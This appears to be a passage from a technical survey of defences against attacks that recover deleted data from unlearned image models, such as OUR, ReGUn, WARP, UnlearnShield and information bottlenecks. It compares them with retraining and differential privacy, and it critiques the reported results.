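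1. Train the model on the forgotten data alone until its hidden layers compute features at right angles (orthogonal) to the ones they computed before.
2. Fine-tune the model on the retained data, with a small l1 penalty that pushes many parameters towards zero.

The first phase is meant to break up the group that the forgotten images form in the hidden layers, which the class attack exploits. It also damages the rest of the model because it uses no retained data. The second phase repairs that damage and lets the model converge properly, which removes the residual that the sample attack exploits.

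The loss for the first phase is

L = sum over forgotten images x and chosen layers l of [F_l(x) · F_l⁰(x)]²

F_l(x) is the list of features that layer l computes now, and F_l⁰(x) is the list it computed before unlearning. Their dot product is zero when they are at right angles. Xiao and colleagues apply the loss to the first, middle and last blocks of the network, which worked better than using three neighbouring blocks.

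Suppose an image's old features were (3, 4). The new features start out the same, so their dot product with the old ones is 25 and the loss, its square, is 625. If training turns them to (4, −3), the loss is 0. But shrinking them to (0.3, 0.4) also cuts the loss, to 6.25, although they still point in the old direction. Xiao and colleagues say elsewhere that they minimise the cosine similarity, which shrinking the features would not reduce.

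The paper's pseudocode gives a different loss, the squared distance between the old and new features. This must be a mistake, because the distance is zero before training begins, so minimising it would leave the model unchanged.

### How well OUR works

The table compares OUR with full retraining. The attack accuracy is the balanced accuracy of the Reminiscence Attack, where guessing scores 50%.

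| Data removed | Attack accuracy: OUR | Retrained | Test accuracy: OUR | Retrained | Time: OUR | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, CIFAR-20 | 52.3% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 78 s | 1,801 s |
| Class, CIFAR-100 | 50.7% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 62.6% | 72 s | 2,719 s |
| Samples, CIFAR-10 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 91 s | 2,402 s |
| Samples, CIFAR-20 | 53.8% | 51.4% | 67.9% | 69.2% | 188 s | 2,313 s |

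OUR took 3% to 8% of the time needed for retraining and lowered test accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The published time range of 2% to 12% also includes the face generator. OUR's protection is most impressive for classes, where the attack still reached about 60% accuracy or more against the best existing methods. For single samples on CIFAR-20, RUM protected slightly better than OUR, limiting the attack to 53.2% accuracy, but its model was three points less accurate on test images.

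Xiao and colleagues also tried leaving out or replacing parts of the method. When they combined the two phases into one, the attack's accuracy rose to 95.5%. Without the l1 penalty, its accuracy on classes rose by 35 points. Replacing the orthogonal loss with random labels, but keeping the second phase, raised it by only 3 to 6 points. If the class test contained 16 forgotten classes, as its figures suggest, one or two could account for that difference. The separate second phase and the penalty seem to matter more than the orthogonal loss, which gives the method its name.

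On the face generator, OUR took 110 seconds, 12% of the time retraining took. Pictures made with the forgotten person's old prompt had an identity score of 0.16, close to the retrained model's 0.13. But the person the model was supposed to keep scored only 0.68, compared with 0.76 in the retrained model. Freezing some parameters, as SalUn does, brought that score back to 0.74 but raised the forgotten person's score to 0.26.

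The Reminiscence Attack needed 75 ± 10 steps to restore the face after OUR and 70 ± 10 after the version with frozen parameters, compared with 65 ± 10 for the retrained model. (The text gives 70 for plain OUR, but the results table gives 75.) These ranges overlap, so the test showed no clear trace of the deletion, but it covered only one forgotten person and could easily have missed a trace.

### What if the attacker knows about OUR?

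Xiao and colleagues did not design an attack specifically against OUR, although they call the attacks they tested on it adaptive. The closest to such an attack is MIA-UP, which applies the owner's unlearning method to its own shadow models. It scored 54.7% on CIFAR-100 classes, the highest of the three class attacks on OUR but close to guessing. Dehghani and colleagues did not include OUR in their independent test of class recovery.

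An attacker with both versions of the model could simply run an image through each and compare the features. OUR deliberately turns the features of forgotten images away from their old directions, while the features of retained images probably change less. If so, the deletion would be easier to spot than after ordinary unlearning. Xiao and colleagues did not test this because they treat attacks that compare versions as a problem for version control.

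Other defences also target residuals. Spotter, which Ha and colleagues proposed along with the Prototypical Relearning Attack, spreads out the features of the forgotten class so that an attacker can no longer use a few examples to recover the rest. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) deals with residuals that appear when someone slightly alters a forgotten image, for example by adding noise. In a test that removed one class from a small five-class dataset, its method, RURK, suppressed these residuals better than a rival that retrains only the top layers, but the rival's accuracy was closer to the retrained model's.

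### Unseen data as the target

Defenders can use reference data too. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, use images the model never saw to decide how it should treat forgotten ones. They argue that methods such as gradient ascent and random labelling only make the model worse on forgotten images, whereas good unlearning should make it respond as if they were new. Their method, ReGUn, repeats these steps:

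1. Take a batch of forgotten images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Draw the same number from each class of a labelled set that the owner kept out of training.
3. Run these unseen images through a frozen copy of the original model and average the probabilities. The result, q, is the target.
4. Train the model to give every forgotten image in the batch the probabilities in q, and to classify a batch of retained images correctly.

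The loss is

L = λ_f · average over forgotten images of KL(q ‖ p(x)) + λ_r · average over retained images of CE(y, p(x))

Here p(x) is the model's list of probabilities for image x. KL measures how far p(x) is from q, and is zero when they match. CE is the ordinary loss for the correct label y, and the two λs set the balance between the terms.

The original model is not an ideal source for the target because it was trained on the forgotten data. Mirlach and colleagues use it because the owner is trying to avoid retraining. They expected the difference to be small, since neither model was trained on the reference images, and a test with a retrained model supported this for randomly chosen samples.

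The averaging in step 3 is a weaker part of the method because it gives every forgotten image in a batch the same target. Suppose a batch contains one cat and one dog, and the frozen model gives an unseen cat 80% for cat and an unseen dog 30% for cat. The target for both forgotten images is then 55% cat and 45% dog, but a model that had never seen the forgotten cat would probably give it about 80% for cat. In a batch with equal numbers from ten classes, the target could be close to 10% for every class, which is nearly the same as the uniform target that Mirlach and colleagues contrast with their own. Using a separate target for each class would avoid this.

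Mirlach and colleagues found that ReGUn performed close to retraining under membership inference and balanced forgetting and accuracy competitively with standard methods. It offers no formal guarantee. The owner must also set aside labelled data that could otherwise have improved the model, and run an extra batch through the frozen copy at each step. ReGUn controls only the model's outputs, so a good match there does not rule out residual traces of the forgotten data in the hidden layers.

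*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* instead makes forgotten data slow to relearn. Its methods still worked when the owner removed 30% or 50% of the data. But unusually slow relearning can itself be evidence of the deletion.

### Deleting or restricting old versions

The simplest defence against attacks that compare versions is to delete the original model, or at least keep it away from anyone who might misuse it. This doesn't reduce accuracy and takes almost no computing time. It also protects against attacks that use only the original model, which recovered nearly as much as comparisons did in some of the text experiments.

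Owners nevertheless have good reasons to keep old versions. They may need to restore one if the unlearned model proves faulty, or to explain a decision that an earlier model made. Some unlearning methods also depend on stored versions. SISA speeds up retraining by saving intermediate parameters for each shard, and *CRFU* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists these as part of SISA's storage overhead. Deleting these parameters would slow the next deletion request.

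The owner also can't delete copies that others hold. People who downloaded an open model still have it, a hosting company may have kept it, and a user may have saved its answers. Once a model has been public, the owner has to assume that someone can compare it with the unlearned version. Releasing updates less often gives attackers fewer versions to compare and mixes more deletions into each one, but it makes people wait longer for their data to be removed.

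### Moving the parameters with WARP

Maheri and colleagues assume that the attacker has both versions of the model, and try to make the difference between them less informative. Their defence, WARP, is added to existing unlearning methods. It relies on the fact that many different sets of parameters can produce the same predictions.

Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a weight of 2, replaces negative results with zero, and passes the result on with a weight of 3. An input of 1 contributes 6 to the next layer. If the owner changes the weights to 4 and 1.5, that input still contributes 6, and the contribution of any other positive input also stays the same. Maheri and colleagues call such a change teleportation.

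They use two versions. The first rescales neurons as in this example. The second, used in most of the experiments, changes each layer only in directions that the retained images hardly use. If the inputs that a neuron receives from retained images always have zero as their second number, the owner can change the second weight without affecting its output for those images. The moves follow the loss

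L = sum over forgotten images of ‖gradient‖² − β · ‖θ − θ_original‖²

where the gradient is that of the model's ordinary loss, and θ is the list of parameters. Lowering the first term makes the forgotten images' gradients smaller. The second rewards distance from the original model, and β sets its weight. The owner alternates these moves with ordinary unlearning steps and cancels any move that raises the loss on retained data too much.

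The table shows the results for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The black-box attack is the version of LiRA that imitates the unlearning, and its shadow models also use WARP. The white-box attack compares an image's gradients in the two models. PGU restricts gradient ascent to directions that should not affect the retained data, and Bad Teacher trains the model to match the outputs of a deliberately incompetent one on the forgotten data.

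| Unlearning method | Black-box AUC without and with WARP | White-box AUC without and with WARP | Test accuracy without and with WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.545, 0.516 | 0.642, 0.614 | 80.8%, 79.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.543, 0.526 | 0.700, 0.657 | 81.5%, 81.3% |
| PGU | 0.636, 0.631 | 0.659, 0.533 | 80.4%, 80.8% |
| SalUn | 0.572, 0.565 | 0.721, 0.705 | 80.2%, 80.3% |
| SFRon | 0.509, 0.506 | 0.670, 0.629 | 81.4%, 81.1% |
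| Bad Teacher | 0.725, 0.661 | 0.938, 0.907 | 81.6%, 81.8% |

Maheri and colleagues report that WARP cuts the attacker's advantage (how far the AUC is from 0.5) by up to 64% in the black-box setting and 92% in the white-box setting. The 64% cut is for NegGrad+, where the attack had little advantage even without WARP. The 92% cut is for PGU, but it comes to 79% when calculated from the AUCs in their table. For SalUn and Bad Teacher, the white-box cut calculated the same way is only 7%.

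Some people remain much more exposed than average. Among the 1% of forgotten images that the model had memorised most strongly, WARP lowered the black-box AUC after SalUn from 0.910 to 0.826, still far above the 0.565 for all forgotten images.

WARP affects black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's predictions, because its second version can change the outputs for forgotten images. This version preserves predictions only for retained images, and only approximately. It also changes where the next unlearning step starts.

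On average, WARP made unlearning take 27% longer, though NegGrad+ became 32% faster because it needed fewer epochs. A quicker approximation, FastWARP, reduces the extra work. Bad Teacher took 30 seconds alone, 55 with WARP and 35 with FastWARP. In tests with NegGrad+, FastWARP changed test accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

### Can an attacker undo the moves?

Maheri and colleagues used the rescaling version of WARP against reconstruction. It lowered the quality of the rebuilt ImageNet photographs from 10.7 to 7.4 decibels. Even without the defence, the reconstructions were no closer to the originals, pixel by pixel, than a plain grey rectangle would be, so this is weak evidence that WARP would stop an effective attack.

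They also tested an attacker who knew about the rescaling and searched for the image and the scaling factors together. The joint search helped when the factors were all close to 1, but not when they varied as widely as in the main experiment.

An attacker may be able to undo the rescaling more easily by dividing each neuron's incoming weight by its size and multiplying the outgoing weight by the same amount. In the example above, the weights 2 and 3 become 1 and 6, and so do 4 and 1.5. Doing this to both models would remove the rescaling without any search and leave mainly the change from unlearning. Maheri and colleagues did not test this method. It would not undo the other version of WARP, which changes more than the scale of each neuron.

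### Changing the direction of the difference

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearnShield*, leave the unlearning method alone and adjust the finished model. Unlearning inversion looks for an image whose gradient points in the same direction as the difference between the two versions, so their defence changes that direction. If Δ is the difference, the owner adds a small change δ to the unlearned model's parameters and chooses it to minimise

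L = 1 + cos(Δ, Δ + δ) + λ₁·‖δ‖² + λ₂·‖change in the model's output for the forgotten image‖

The cosine term turns the difference away from its old direction. For example, if Δ is (2, 0) and δ is (−2, 2), the new difference is (0, 2), at right angles to the old one. The second term keeps the change small, and the third keeps the model from relearning the image.

Xue and colleagues tested this on 100 single-image deletions. On CIFAR-10, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the reconstructions and the originals fell from 0.75 to 0.29, and LPIPS, where higher means less alike, rose from 0.014 to 0.218. Test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.2%, and the defence took about 0.4 seconds. On STL-10, SSIM fell from 0.73 to 0.33, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. Defences used against gradient attacks in federated learning did worse. Deleting 90% of the gradient entries left SSIM at 0.56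 on CIFAR-10, and adding strong random noise reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

This is a large improvement with very little downside. However, Hu and colleagues considered reconstructions too blurred to matter above an LPIPS of 0.5, and 0.218 is still well below that, so some of the pictures may still be recognisable.

Xue and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence, and the results were similar, with an SSIM of 0.31. But this attacker only searched for an image that matched the altered difference, as the ordinary attack does. A better-informed attacker might look for weaknesses in the loss. Its cosine term is lowest when the new difference points in the opposite direction to the old one, and an attacker could undo that by reversing the sign. Xue and colleagues don't report the final angle, so it is unclear how much this would help.

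### Training the original model to reveal less

Wang and colleagues protect against attackers who compare the outputs of the two versions, but the owner has to plan ahead. The original model must have an information bottleneck, a stage that keeps as little information about each image as possible while still allowing the model to predict the label. The training loss is

L = β·I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y)

where Z is the compressed version of an image X, Y is the label, and I measures how much one reveals about the other. A larger β discards more of the image. Their unlearning method, CRFU, then removes what Z reveals about the forgotten images.

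On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0 to 1 reduced the AUC of a membership attack from 0.821 to 0.571 and increased the error of a reconstruction attack by 32%. Test accuracy fell from 84.75% to 82.95%. On MNIST, the reconstruction error nearly tripled and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

These tests removed only nine images. When Wang and colleagues removed 6% of the CIFAR-10 training data, CRFU took 0.7 seconds, compared with 519 seconds for retraining, but the model's test accuracy was 75.2% instead of 86.7%. They also set β to 0.0001 in that experiment. Even a value ten times higher had lowered the membership AUC only from 0.821 to 0.810. The accuracy after a large deletion with strong protection is therefore unknown and could be even lower.

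### What retraining guarantees

Retraining leaves no residual influence from the deleted data, but an attacker can still compare the retrained model with the original, which is how Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records. Retraining also doesn't prevent someone from restoring a removed class with a few examples.

Retraining loses little or no accuracy beyond what the missing data would have contributed, but the computation must be repeated for every deletion request. Retraining the small classifiers in the OUR experiments took 30 to 45 minutes. SISA retrains only part of the system, but Wang and colleagues point out that it becomes less efficient as requests become more frequent.

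### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy covers both leaks, because it limits what any version reveals about one record in the first place. In its strictest form, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[model trained on the first dataset is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[model trained on the second is in S]

Differential privacy limits every membership attack, including future ones. An attack's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. With ε at 1, an attacker who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 non-members can identify at most 0.27% of members. With ε at 16, the factor is almost nine million, so the formula gives no useful limit.

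With differential privacy, a record still has a small influence on the model until the owner retrains, so the method does not delete data. The owner also has to add noise from the start of training. Maheri and colleagues note that certified unlearning methods of this kind require an original model trained with the same noise, and a simpler loss than deep networks have.

They still added such noise during unlearning, to compare it with WARP. With the noise set for a nominal ε of 1, test accuracy fell to 68.2% and the black-box AUC was 0.523. At a nominal ε of 16, accuracy was 79.8% but the AUC rose to 0.650. NegGrad+ with WARP had 79.7% accuracy and an AUC of 0.516. Adding noise late can therefore work badly, but this isn't a fair test of differential privacy, because none of these models had a valid guarantee. NegGrad+ without a defence had an AUC of only 0.545, so something other than the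 amount of noise must have made the model with a nominal ε of 16 leak more.

The usual guarantee is also too weak to hide a whole class. If ε is 0.1 for each of the 500 training images in a CIFAR-100 class, the standard bound for the class is 500 × 0.1 = 50, which puts no practical limit on an attacker's ability to detect the class. A company that wants to hide whether it ever had a certain person's photographs would need a guarantee that covers all of them together, which requires more noise and usually lowers accuracy further.
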